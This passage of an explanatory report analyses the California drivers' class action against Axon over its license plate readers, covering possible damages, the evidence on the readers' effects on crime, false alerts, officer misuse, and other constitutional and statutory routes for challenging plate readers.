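According to Stenlund, the drivers want "more than $5 million." That figure is almost certainly the threshold for getting into federal court. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, federal courts can hear a class action if the combined claims exceed $5 million, the class has at least 100 members, and at least one member comes from a different state than a defendant. California drivers suing an Arizona company meet the last condition. At $2,500 each, 2,001 drivers are enough to exceed $5 million.

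The $5 million figure makes no sense as an estimate of the total Axon could owe. Split among two million drivers, it would be $2.50 each, and the statutory minimum is $2,500. If all of them recovered that minimum, Axon would owe $5 billion.

The per-read totals depend on an unlikely reading of the act. The act sets a minimum for a harmed individual's damages and does not mention a sum for each violation. Counting reads is also a poor fit for the drivers' main claim, because failing to publish a policy is one continuing omission, however many times a camera reads a plate. In *Mata*, the plaintiffs reached $57.5 billion by multiplying $2,500 by 23 million people, not by the number of reads. DRN made 1.8 billion scans in California between 2017 and 2023, according to the ACLU brief. At $2,500 each, those scans would come to $4.5 trillion, roughly what California's economy produces in a year.

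Courts have sometimes accepted similar arithmetic. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violated the state's biometric privacy law each time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without consent. The hamburger chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once. But the Illinois law set damages for "each violation", and California's minimum damages provision does not contain those words.

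### What keeps the sums down

Axon probably can't defeat certification just by arguing that the damages would ruin it. In *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge may not refuse to certify a class on the ground that total damages would be out of proportion to the harm. It later applied the same reasoning to uphold the class in *Patel v. Facebook*. Courts therefore consider limits on damages later in a case.

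The judge's discretion could limit what Axon owes, because under the act a court "may" award damages. The federal driver privacy law has a nearly identical provision with the same $2,500 minimum. In *Kehoe v. Fidelity Federal Bank & Trust* (2005), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that "may" lets a trial judge decide what award is appropriate. The judge in Axon's case could do the same and award a total of less than $2,500 per driver. The drivers would reply that a judge who awards damages must respect the minimum, which would otherwise mean little.

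The Constitution also limits the total award. Under a standard the Supreme Court set in 1919, an award violates due process, the guarantee of fair treatment by the government, if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a seller of weight-loss products had made more than 1.8 million illegal automated calls. At the legal minimum of $500 per call, damages came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether that total violated due process.

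The Ninth Circuit expected total awards to fail this test only rarely. Its factors include the size of the award, how long the violations lasted, how blameworthy the defendant was, and whether the violations were technical. Axon could call a missing web page a technical violation that cost nobody any money. The drivers could answer that the policy is the act's main protection and that Axon went without one for years. A billion-dollar award for a missing policy, with no proof of misuse, would be a strong candidate for reduction, but judges have no formula for how much to cut.

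Most large class actions never reach that point because the two sides settle. In a recent privacy case, the health plan Kaiser agreed to pay $46 million for a class of about 13.1 million people, or about $3.50 each, according to the court's order in *John Does 1-5*. Deductions would leave about $27.5 million, or $2.10 each. Settlements usually pay only people who file claims, so they can receive more than the average. Lawyers for thousands of other plan members objected to the Kaiser deal, and a judge has to approve any class settlement as fair.

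Strong claims with a statutory minimum can settle for much more. Facebook paid $650 million to settle *Patel* after the Ninth Circuit upheld the plaintiffs' standing and the certification of the class. The bank in *Kehoe* had bought the records of more than 500,000 drivers. It settled for $50 million, though minimum damages for all of them would have come to over $1 billion.

If Axon paid Kaiser's $3.50 each to a class of five million drivers, the settlement would cost $17.5 million. This figure is also only an illustration. The actual amount would depend on how the judge rules on standing, whether Axon is an operator, and class certification. Axon has little reason to pay much before those rulings, but if it lost all three, it would risk owing billions of dollars at trial.

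### Punitive damages and legal fees

To win punitive damages, the drivers would have to prove that Axon willfully or recklessly disregarded the law. They could point to the policies that Flock and Vigilant published and, from February 2026, to *Bartholomew*. Axon could respond that no court had ruled that a company in its position was an operator, so it had good reason to think the act didn't apply to it. This defense seems fairly strong unless internal documents show that Axon's lawyers warned it to publish a policy.

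Even if the drivers prove willfulness, a large award of ordinary damages might limit the punitive damages they can collect. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that when ordinary damages are substantial, due process may allow only about the same amount in punitive damages.

The act also lets a court make the losing company pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees. After years of litigation, those fees could reach millions of dollars even if only a few drivers recovered anything. In a settlement, the lawyers usually take their fees from the settlement fund, and judges in the Ninth Circuit treat 25% as the normal share.

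### How much Axon could afford

Paying the minimum to about 1.1 million drivers would take all of the $2.7 billion in revenue that analysts expected for Axon in 2025. Revenue overstates what Axon could pay, since most of it goes to costs. The illustrative settlement of $17.5 million would equal about two days of the revenue analysts expected for 2026.

Investors may not learn much about the risk from Axon's securities filings. Federal rules require public companies to describe important lawsuits, but a company can usually leave out a damages claim worth no more than 10% of its current assets. For Axon, a $5 million claim would fall far below that level, while a $2.5 billion claim would not. Accounting rules also require a company to disclose a significant loss that is reasonably possible, and to set aside a reserve once a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. Axon's annual report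 for 2026, due around the start of March 2027, will be the first since the drivers sued. If it doesn't mention a reserve for the case, Axon may simply consider it too early to estimate a loss.

### What an injunction could require

The drivers could win an injunction for the whole class even if the judge refused to certify a class for damages. Rule 23 allows a separate kind of class when the defendant has treated everyone the same way and one order would help them all. The judge would not have to weigh shared questions against individual ones, count plate reads or work out who was driving. The named plaintiffs would need to show that they are likely to be harmed again. That should be easy for anyone who still drives past Axon's cameras, if the judge accepts their theory of harm.

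The simplest order would require Axon to publish a policy with all seven required items. If the drivers proved that Axon had also violated an operator's other duties, the judge could order it to record the purpose of every search, including for police departments that have not configured their logs to do so. The judge would have trouble justifying a maximum retention period or a ban on sharing between California police departments, because the act contains neither.

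An order to delete reads that Axon collected without a policy would be more contentious. The police own that data under Axon's contracts and are not defendants, and some of the reads may be evidence in criminal cases. The judge would probably want to hear from the police departments first. The departments could object on the same grounds to an order shutting down the cameras until Axon published a policy, though Axon could end the shutdown quickly by publishing one.

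Axon could also post a policy now without admitting that it is an operator, as FlashParking did. It would still face claims for damages going back to 2023. But the drivers would have less need for an injunction, and people whose plates Axon's cameras first read after the policy was posted would have a much weaker claim.

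## What harms and benefits have license plate readers shown in practice?

License plate readers help police make arrests and find some stolen cars, and the best study so far suggests that they modestly reduce car theft. They have also led police to stop and sometimes jail innocent people, and some officers have used them to track partners and exes. Nearly all the documented wrongful arrests and searches for partners and exes involve Flock. The clearest documented problem with Axon's readers is in Los Angeles, where they alerted officers to 161 cars that turned out not to be stolen.

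### Do plate readers reduce crime?

Police departments usually judge license plate readers by the cases they help solve. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) says that searches of plate data played a key role in 294 cases in 2024, and that the readers supported 208 arrests and the recovery of 223 stolen vehicles. Officers ran more than 140,000 searches that year, almost 500 per case, although one investigation can involve many searches.

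Such counts don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway. San Diego addresses that question only for homicides. It says readers helped in a third of the city's 35 homicides, and that police could not have solved four of those cases without the readers. Flock Safety claims that police solve 10% of all reported US crime with its technology, but that figure relies on a survey of its customers, who may credit Flock even when other evidence would have been enough.

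Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, wrote in City Journal that the strongest early studies were two randomized experiments with license plate readers on patrol cars. In one, researchers at George Mason University sent the cars to places with a lot of auto theft and detected no effect on theft. In the other, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), patrols with readers made more arrests and recovered more stolen vehicles, but theft did not fall.

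A 2013 study compared patrols that used license plate readers with patrols that checked plates by hand. Car theft fell only on the routes where plates were checked by hand, and only in the weeks after the patrols, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*.

These studies predate Axon's first plate reader by years, so they tested older equipment. But they did test readers on patrol cars, and Los Angeles alone has about 1,500 patrol cars with Axon readers.

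Early studies of fixed cameras had weaker designs. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, found that police in Charlotte, North Carolina, which had a large network, solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. But the improvement could have been chance once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)*, found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes after Atlantic City expanded its network, but the Reason Foundation points out that the city had started another anti-crime program in the same month.

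A larger 2026 study by Mourtgos and Adams compared 216 police agencies that had installed Flock cameras at different times with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. (The Reason Foundation puts the comparison group at 3,108.) In the first year, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount, which suggests that the cameras, rather than a general drop in crime, reduced vehicle theft.

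The other results were less impressive. The share of vehicle thefts that police solved by arrest rose by about 16%, but it had begun rising before the cameras went live. Even a 16% rise would lift the 2023 national rate only from 8.2% to about 9.5%. Police did not recover a noticeably larger share of stolen vehicles, but they typically recovered vehicles about six hours sooner.

Flock supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The main weakness is that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft, which might explain some of the drop. But some of the comparison agencies may have had other companies' readers, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

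The study provides fairly good evidence that fixed cameras deter some car theft. It does not show whether the benefit comes from hotlist alerts or from searches of stored plate reads. The difference matters for privacy because only the searches require police to keep reads of ordinary cars.

### How often are alerts wrong?

Hardly any scans match a hotlist. In Austin, Texas, fixed Flock cameras made about 64 million scans in nine months and produced 13,122 matches, or about one for every 5,000 scans, according to figures in the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025). The number of scans is an estimate because the police failed to save some of the data before Flock deleted it. The auditor left out matches from the city's Axon readers, which are mounted on patrol cars and may scan the same plate several times in traffic.

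Because wanted cars are rare, even an accurate reader can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a camera makes a million reads, and 200 are of cars police want. If it misreads a plate as a wanted one once in every 2,000 reads, it will also produce 500 false alerts, and 71% of its alerts will be false.

Those numbers are only an illustration, but police in Roseville, California, had the same result with Flock. Over two years, Flock's cameras sent them 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars used in felonies, and 71% of the alerts came from misread plates, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Officers could have caught most of those mistakes before making a stop by comparing the photo with the alert.

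The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing San Jose and Norfolk, Virginia, over their cameras, also quotes Flock's claim to capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. It concludes from this that Flock makes more than a billion wrong reads a month. That estimate may be too high, because the cameras may fail to read some of the other seven plates at all, rather than misread them. Neither figure measures how often Axon's cameras misread a plate.

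### Axon's readers in Los Angeles

The most detailed evidence on Axon's readers is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). It covers August and September 2025, when the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) read plates 210.6 million times with cameras from Axon, Motorola and Flock. Axon's software recorded about 50,000 alerts from the readers in patrol cars, but these alerts involved only 5,911 different plates, partly because several police cars at one scene can each get an alert for the same car.

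The alerts led officers to recover 337 stolen vehicles and arrest 74 people. In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the hotlist, but investigation showed that the car was not stolen. Axon's cameras apparently read these plates correctly. The inspector general pointed to records that police had not updated, such as a hotlist entry that remains after the owner has the car back.

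There was about one mistaken alert for every two recovered cars, but the figures are rough. Axon's software lets an officer choose only one outcome and records "no action taken" if the officer doesn't choose any. When several officers respond to the same car, they may enter different outcomes. The inspector general warned that the data was not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

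The inspector general took the data on these alerts from Axon's application, but press reports often blamed the alerts on Flock. The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* said Flock had wrongly identified the vehicles as stolen. Senator Josh Hawley (2026), who chairs the Senate subcommittee investigating plate reader companies, also linked the alerts to Flock in a letter to Axon, citing a problem with Axon's own alerts as an example of a competitor's failures. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* cautioned against attributing the alerts only to Flock.

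Hawley also wrote that officers had stopped all 161 vehicles, and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported the same. The inspector general's report does not specify how many of those vehicles officers stopped. According to the report, officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests. In such stops, officers typically draw their weapons and order people out of the car.

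Austin's results look better. The city auditor reviewed all 286 forms officers filled out for stops based on plate alerts and found no incorrect or unjustified stops. Police made 165 arrests and found one missing or endangered person. But the forms describe stops in the officers' own words, and Axon's readers were active only in the last three months of the nine-month period. Austin also lets officers use plate data for stops and arrests only in more serious cases, which probably improves its results.

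### Wrongful stops and arrests

The Institute for Justice lists 37 incidents since 2018, most of them wrongful stops or arrests. Of these, 29 involve Flock, three involve other named companies, and five have no vendor listed. Axon isn't named in any of them, but the list leaves out readers in patrol cars, the only kind Axon sold until 2025.

In an earlier count of 27 cases, camera misreads caused about a third of the mistakes. The rest were human errors, such as typing the wrong plate into a hotlist. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake.

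In Toledo, Ohio, a Flock camera misread a 7 on a license plate as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

A mistake in one hotlist entry can cause license plate readers to flag the wrong cars, even in other states. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a car journalist's account of one such error. The LAPD had reported a plate as 34 DTM, leaving out the two smaller digits in the middle. Flock's system then flagged other cars from the same manufacturer whose plates had the same pattern, including the journalist's in Minnesota, which had the plate 34 10 DTM. Flock said its camera had worked correctly and blamed the police entry.

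Searches by a car's description carry a different risk. San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and did not have its plate number. Flock's software found a similar car that had been five miles away at the time. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent almost a month in jail. Axon's cameras also let police search by make, model and color, which could lead to a similar mistake, but the Institute's list contains no such case involving Axon.

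Even a correct read can lead to a wrongful arrest if police treat it as proof. In Florida, investigators searched Flock's network for a vehicle matching a description and arrested the owner of one they found. According to Hawley's letter, she spent 13 days in jail and faced eight felony counts, three of them for vehicular homicide. Prosecutors dropped the charges seven months later.

### Searches for personal reasons

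Officers have used plate readers to follow people they know. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer who allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times. He gave "investigation" as the reason each time. The victims discovered the searches by looking up their plates on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a site that collects public search logs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

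The department's own investigators were not a reliable check either. City Journal reported that prosecutors later charged one of the internal affairs detectives on the case with running 20 searches of his own, which he had logged as "test" or "training".

In July 2026, police arrested five former officers in Albany, Georgia, after an internal audit found repeated Flock searches with no apparent police purpose. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) includes a California case in which San Jose police fired an officer for allegedly using Flock to track a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser.

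That database lists 279 incidents, including camera errors and allegations that police are still investigating, so the total is not a count of proven misconduct. It also does not show how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many improper searches go unnoticed.

The reasons officers enter for their searches are often too vague to show whether a search was justified. In Norfolk, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". In one Missouri city, 85% of searches had a one-word explanation, and fewer than 3% referred to a criminal case. California's state auditor found in 2020 that none of the four agencies it examined had ever audited any user's searches.

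Police misused databases long before they had plate readers. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which officers and staff lost their jobs or faced suspension for misusing confidential records. Plate readers make such misuse more dangerous because they can show an abuser where someone is now.

Axon does not appear in any of the database's entries from September to early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that Axon's readers are safer, because Flock has a much bigger network, and reporters and websites have been searching Flock's logs for longer. In late September 2026, Cox wrote that 404 Media was still filing records requests around the country to find out how police use Axon's readers.

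### What did Senator Hawley ask Axon?

On September 2, 2026, Hawley sent Axon a letter asking it to answer ten questions and provide twelve sets of documents by September 16. He had written to Flock a week earlier, and he sent similar letters to Motorola and the camera company Verkada, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026).

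Answers to several of Hawley's questions would fill gaps in the evidence about Axon. He asked how many confirmed cases of misuse the company knew of in each year since 2021, and whether Axon, the customer or someone else noticed each one first. He also asked how accurately its system identifies vehicles, how often alerts prove wrong, and for every document about people whom police stopped or arrested because of a mistaken identification.

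Other questions covered statewide and national searches, links to commercial data brokers, and whether Axon had ever tested data from a security breach.

No public reply from Axon had appeared by early December, though it may have replied privately. Flock said in August that it would answer Hawley's questions directly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Why did cities move from Flock to Axon?

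Many cities left Flock over privacy concerns, especially after reports that outside agencies could search their data. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that many agencies wanted to switch to Axon "specifically because of the controls and privacy work that we've done", according to FOX 10 Phoenix.

Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, decided not to renew its Flock contract, and its police are considering Axon's Outpost. Axon already supplies other technology to the department, and the city says that having one vendor would make its systems easier to manage, according to *If You Love Flock Wait Till You Hear About Axon* (McCray Jones, 2026), an essay for the ACLU of Wisconsin. Kenosha, also in Wisconsin, has already switched.

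Convenience may matter as much as privacy when police departments choose plate readers. A department that already keeps its body camera footage in Axon Evidence has an obvious reason to buy its plate readers from Axon too.

Los Angeles differs because it already had Axon readers in its patrol cars. The LAPD let its Flock agreement expire on July 11, 2026 and stopped using 138 Flock cameras, saying it wanted clearer terms on privacy, data ownership and outside access. It still had agreements with Axon and Motorola, Fortune (2026) reported. The break may not last, because the department is negotiating a new contract with Flock, according to Los Angeles City Council District 13.

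The Arizona cities of Surprise and Chandler canceled their Flock contracts in August, as did Pinal County. FOX 10 Phoenix described Axon as filling the gap but did not say that any of the three had bought Axon's plate readers.

It is unclear how many cities have switched from Flock to Axon. In August, 404 Media counted "a handful". The Wall Street Journal counted roughly 50 cities and counties that had canceled or rejected Flock contracts since early 2025, according to Biometric Update. Places that leave Flock do not always buy from Axon, and some of those 50 may have given up fixed cameras altogether.

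### Would Axon's safeguards make a difference?

Axon told Kentucky legislators that outside agencies can search a city's license plate data only with the city's permission. If this limit works as promised, it addresses the main complaint about Flock.

Axon's rule that officers must select a type of offense would do less to stop them from misusing local data. The Milwaukee officer could have chosen an offense from a menu as easily as he typed "investigation". A log would record his searches, but someone would still have to read it and become suspicious.

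Smith told investors that Axon planned to build AI tools "to watch for anomalous search behavior". The tools could flag an officer who repeatedly looks up the same plate. Axon did not answer FOX 10 Phoenix's questions about how they would work.

Flock already sells a tool that flags suspicious patterns, which led one Georgia department to fire five officers, according to City Journal. In August, Flock said it would require its police customers to use its audit tool and would automatically lock out accounts with abnormal activity, according to Webull. Axon seems to be catching up with Flock in auditing.

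In Los Angeles, Axon's data was also less separate from Flock's than Axon's testimony might suggest. The inspector general found that Axon Evidence could not search reads by plate, so Axon had arranged for the LAPD to search them through Flock's application. The department had no written agreement with either company on how to protect the data in that application, and the inspector general could not tell what access Flock had to it. Less than two months after that report, Axon told the Kentucky legislators that data stays within an agency's own environment "at all times". The LAPD may have approved the connection, or Axon's newer systems may no longer need Flock, but a city that chose Axon to keep its data away from Flock would want to check whether its own system uses Flock's application.

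Critics of plate readers argue that better controls don't solve the main problem. McCray Jones acknowledges that Axon limits some sharing but calls a switch from Flock "a vendor change", because police can still search a record of where people have driven. McCray Jones adds that buying everything from Axon could make matters worse, since one company would then connect a city's plate readers, body cameras, drones and evidence files. In *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, a July 2026 blog post, the security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that switching from Flock to Axon makes a difference.

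A Wisconsin case shows how stored travel records can bring a driver under further suspicion even when police follow the rules. Deputies in Brown County used Flock's plate readers to find a man with an outstanding warrant, an ordinary use of the technology. The search also showed his repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. According to the Reason Foundation, the deputies cited those trips and a claimed smell of marijuana to justify searching his car for drugs.

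Axon's safeguards would not prevent that kind of use, because the deputies had a legitimate reason to search. A shorter retention period might, since police can't search reads that the system has deleted. But Axon lets its customers decide how long to keep reads, and the LAPD keeps its Axon reads for five years. Its officers can search the most recent two years, and a manager can retrieve older reads on special request.

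## Why sue the company instead of the police?

The argument for suing police departments is that they choose where Axon's cameras go and search the plate data. But judges have rejected most constitutional challenges to plate readers, and the people bringing them have mostly sought court orders, not money. Under the ALPR Privacy Act, a driver harmed by a violation can recover at least $2,500, and the law covers companies as well as public agencies.

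| Route | Whom it reaches | What the challenger needs | What a win can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Police and cities | Proof that storing or searching reads is an unreasonable search | A court order, often with only token damages |
| California Constitution | Police and cities, and sometimes companies | Proof of an unreasonable search or a serious invasion of privacy | Mainly a court order |
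| ALPR Privacy Act | Operators and end-users, public or private | Proof of a violation that harmed the driver | Damages and a court order |
| New law or council vote | Whomever the lawmakers choose | Enough votes | Any limit, including removal of the cameras |

### Do police need a warrant to search stored reads?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If looking up a car's stored plate reads counts as a search, police would generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. The Congressional Research Service (2025) treats whether a camera may read the plate in the first place as a separate question. Courts generally allow the reading because the plate is in plain view.

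The usual argument against requiring a warrant is that roads are public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper hidden in a drum of chemicals to follow a car. The US Supreme Court held that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another, since anyone could have watched them go by.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that argument. Without a warrant, police had obtained phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect had been near over 127 days, with an average of 101 location points a day. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", even if they make many of them in public. Before digital records, police could follow a suspect for a while but could rarely afford to for months. The phone records also let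 police see where someone had been before they suspected that person.

Like phone tracking, plate readers are cheap and let police look up a person's past movements. But a phone goes indoors with its owner and keeps transmitting its location, while a plate reader records a car only when it drives past. The disagreement is therefore largely about how complete a record must be before *Carpenter* applies.

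In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*, which involved only a few hours of Google location data, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The decision makes it harder for police to argue that only months of tracking count as a search, but they can still argue that plate readers reveal much less than phones.

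### The suit against Norfolk

The Institute for Justice sued Norfolk, Virginia, in October 2024 on behalf of two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington. The case was the first civil suit against plate readers to survive a government's motion to dismiss, according to the institute's *Three San Jose Residents File Federal Class Action Lawsuit* (2026).

Norfolk had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters. Over four and a half months in early 2025, they photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026). In a typical 21-day retention period, the system recorded each car's full plate two or three times a day. On days with more than one read of a car, the reads were about 45 to 50 minutes apart on average.

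On January 27, 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for Norfolk without a trial. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), he found that the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements. Two or three reads a day is far fewer than the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter*. Davis also warned that a network could become intrusive enough to violate the Constitution, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". A city spokesperson described the ruling less cautiously, saying the court had found the cameras "fully compliant with the Constitution", according to Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk's license plate reader use constitutional*.

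Part of the ruling could help the drivers suing Axon. Norfolk argued that the plaintiffs had no standing because police had never looked up their plates. Davis agreed that they could not challenge the searches, but held that they could challenge the photographing and storage of their plates because both were already happening. He relied partly on *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2011), in which the Ninth Circuit let a telephone customer sue over the mass interception of communications.

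The drivers suing Axon could cite both decisions to argue that a read can injure a driver even if no officer looks it up. *Jewel* binds the judge in their case, unlike the Norfolk ruling. Axon could respond that both cases involved constitutional claims about government surveillance, while this one involves a company's duties under a state statute.

The Norfolk plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, and their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) in April. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) supports them, arguing that police can combine plate data with other records to infer people's identities. No decision had appeared by early December.

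The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in that court. In 2021, the Fourth Circuit narrowly ruled against a Baltimore program whose planes filmed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People appeared only as blurred dots, but the court found that police could identify them using other information. Norfolk's cameras identify cars much more easily than the planes did, but they cover only a small share of the city's roads.

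### Why do judges disagree?

In October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled that a deputy had needed a warrant to search Flock's database. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), the deputy had looked up a car because it had California plates, and typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons without having seen any violation. The search returned more than 50 sightings in several states from a month of data.

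In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected that reasoning. He wrote that the database gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" (quoted in Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

The amount of data only partly explains why judges reach different results. At two or three reads a day, Norfolk's database would hold roughly 40 to 60 reads of each plaintiff's car at any time, about as many as the Oklahoma deputy found. But the Norfolk reads all came from one city, and nobody had searched for them. Judge Hill was ruling on a search that an officer had run for almost no reason.

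Lewis's view is still the usual one. *Reason* describes challenges to plate reader searches as almost uniformly unsuccessful. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, is considering the issue in *United States v. Sturdivant* and could change that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the ACLU filed a brief in the case on November 9 asking the court to require a warrant (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

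The Oklahoma, Alabama and Ohio cases are criminal prosecutions. A defendant who successfully challenges the license plate reader evidence can keep it out of court, but the cameras stay in operation and other drivers get no remedy.

### The federal suit against San Jose

Three San Jose residents sued their city in April 2026, also with the Institute for Justice. They want to represent every resident whose car the city's cameras have photographed since April 2025. They allege that the city's 474 Flock cameras took more than 360 million images in 2024 and that nearly 300 other government bodies had access to the data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*.

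They want a court to order the city to delete license plate reads within 24 hours unless it has a warrant. Police could still get alerts about wanted cars, but they would lose most of their ability to search past reads.

The plaintiffs want $1 each in nominal damages, which would recognize that the government violated their rights without putting a price on the injury. A driver who won against Axon would get at least $2,500, the statutory minimum.

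In May, the judge gave San Jose more time to respond to the complaint. Menconi reported that the case was still pending in October, and coverage up to early December mentions no ruling on whether the cameras are constitutional. The San Jose case is in the same federal district as the Axon case, but a Fourth Amendment ruling would not settle what a company must publish under California law.

### Why the Fourth Amendment doesn't normally reach Axon

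The Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private companies. The San Jose plaintiffs are suing under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that allows lawsuits against people who violate constitutional rights while acting "under color of" state law. The Norfolk plaintiffs used the same law, and each group sued the city and its police, but not Flock.

A private company can be liable under Section 1983 if its work is tied closely enough to the government's, but selling to the government is not enough. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it fired teachers, even though nearly all its money came from public funds.

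Drivers could argue that Axon acts jointly with police because it stores the plate reads police collect, checks them against hotlists and alerts officers to matches. Axon's main defense under the ALPR Privacy Act, that it handles the data only on behalf of police, would help this argument a little because it makes Axon's work look like part of a police operation. But the drivers would still have to persuade a judge that the operation is an unreasonable search, which most challengers have failed to do.

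### Suits under the California Constitution

The California Constitution has its own ban on unreasonable searches and a separate right to privacy. In November 2025, the EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose under both provisions on behalf of two nonprofits, one serving immigrants and the other Muslims. They asked the court to require police to get a warrant before searching plate data.

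They did not ask the city to remove its cameras. EFF quoted Huy Tran, the immigrant group's director, as saying the case "does not raise the question of whether these cameras should be used". At the time, San Jose kept license plate reads for a year, unusually long for a California police agency. It has since cut the period to 30 days, which may make the program easier to defend.

Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj of the Santa Clara County Superior Court dismissed the suit on October 2, 2026. Nishar and Crocker argue that the ruling ignored Supreme Court decisions about how much a collection of location data can reveal. The groups are appealing, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026). If they win a published appeals decision, it could require warrants well beyond San Jose, because trial courts throughout California would normally have to follow it.

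A newer suit in San Diego asks for much more. The Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), which advocates for refugees, sued the city on September 29, 2026, represented by the local ACLU. PANA argues that the city's 500 cameras violate the state right to privacy, and alleges that four are near a Muslim civil rights organization and another four near a reproductive health clinic, according to its *San Diego sued over police use of automated license plate readers* (2026).

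PANA wants the city to stop using plate readers, end the related contracts and take down the streetlight cameras that read plates, according to PANA's *ACLU asks court to compel San Diego to do away with Flock* (2026). If PANA won, San Diego police would lose the technology. Early coverage reports no ruling, and the San Jose dismissal is a bad sign for PANA because the two suits rely on the same privacy clause.

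That clause could also apply to Axon. In a 1994 case about drug tests for college athletes, the California Supreme Court held that people can enforce the state right to privacy against private organizations, but they must show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of it. El-Hajj followed an earlier California ruling that drivers have no such expectation on public streets, so Axon would have a strong defense. The state constitution also sets no minimum damages.

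### Using the ALPR Privacy Act against public agencies

The act lets drivers sue a police department because its definition of a person includes public agencies. But a claim about a missing policy can succeed only if the department has failed to publish one. Suits against public agencies have instead focused on data sharing, because the act restricts who may receive an agency's data.

A retired public servant sued San Francisco in December 2025, claiming that the city's use of Flock cameras violated the Fourth Amendment and that giving out-of-state agencies access to the data broke state law. He proposed a class of San Francisco residents with California driver's licenses and asked the court to order the city to stop using the cameras and delete the data. He dropped the case a month later, before the city had responded, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City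 and County of San Francisco*, so no judge ruled on his claims.

In 2021, three Marin County residents sued their sheriff for sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. The sheriff agreed in a settlement the following year to stop, but the agreement applied only to that office.

The state can also enforce the act. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for sharing plate data with police in other states. Bonta says the act lets California agencies share plate data only with other public agencies in the state, and that El Cajon kept sharing it with outside police despite the state's warnings. The state wants the court to make the city comply, so drivers would not receive damages.

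The El Cajon case matters more to the drivers suing Flock than to those suing Axon. It could clarify when California police may share data outside the state, but Axon's duty to publish a policy depends on whether Axon is an operator or end-user.

Suing a public agency for money is also harder than suing a company, because of two California rules that don't apply to Axon. People must generally present their claim to the agency first, often within six months of the injury, and they cannot recover punitive damages from the agency.

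### Could new laws do more?

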